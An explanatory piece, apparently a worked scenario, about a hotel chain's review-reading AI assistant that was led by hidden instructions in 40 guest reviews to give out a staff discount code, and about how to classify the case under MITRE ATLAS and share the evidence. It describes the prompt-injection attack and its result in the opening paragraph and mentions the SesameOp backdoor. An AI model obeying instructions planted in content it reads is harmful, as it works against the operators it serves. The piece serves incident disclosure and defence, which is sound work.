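A hotel chain has an AI assistant that reads guest reviews before it answers questions about a hotel. While investigating a fall in revenue, the chain's staff find that someone has posted 40 reviews containing hidden instructions, and that the assistant has been giving out a staff discount code. They can't find a published account of anything similar and assume they have discovered a new technique.

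The hotel chain probably hasn't found a new technique. "Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application" (AML.T0093) already covers malicious prompts that an attacker submits through a public application for an AI to read later, and reviews fit that description well. But the chain's logs are better evidence of that technique. MITRE labelled it Demonstrated in July 2026, and the logs might justify changing the label to Realized.

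The chain should first tell the assistant's developer and cancel the code. It should also check who posted the reviews, since reviews from a security researcher or a bored guest would be weaker evidence of a real threat than reviews from a group that sold the codes.

An incident report to MITRE is the most private way to share the evidence, but other organisations couldn't cite the report or easily judge the logs. The form that Longpre and colleagues examined has 15 required fields and doesn't allow anonymous reports.

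If its lawyers agree, the chain would do better to publish a short account without guests' names or the exact text of the reviews. It could submit the account to ATLAS as a case study under the existing entry and also send it to ATT&CK's maintainers.

If no existing entry had fitted, the public account would have mattered even more. On 3 November 2025, Microsoft published a report on SesameOp, a backdoor that used an OpenAI programming interface to receive commands. Fifty-one days later, MITRE created an ATLAS entry that cites the report, and as of July 2026 the entry was labelled Realized. A hotel chain will get less attention than Microsoft, but a page of redacted evidence would still give the maintainers evidence to check and cite.
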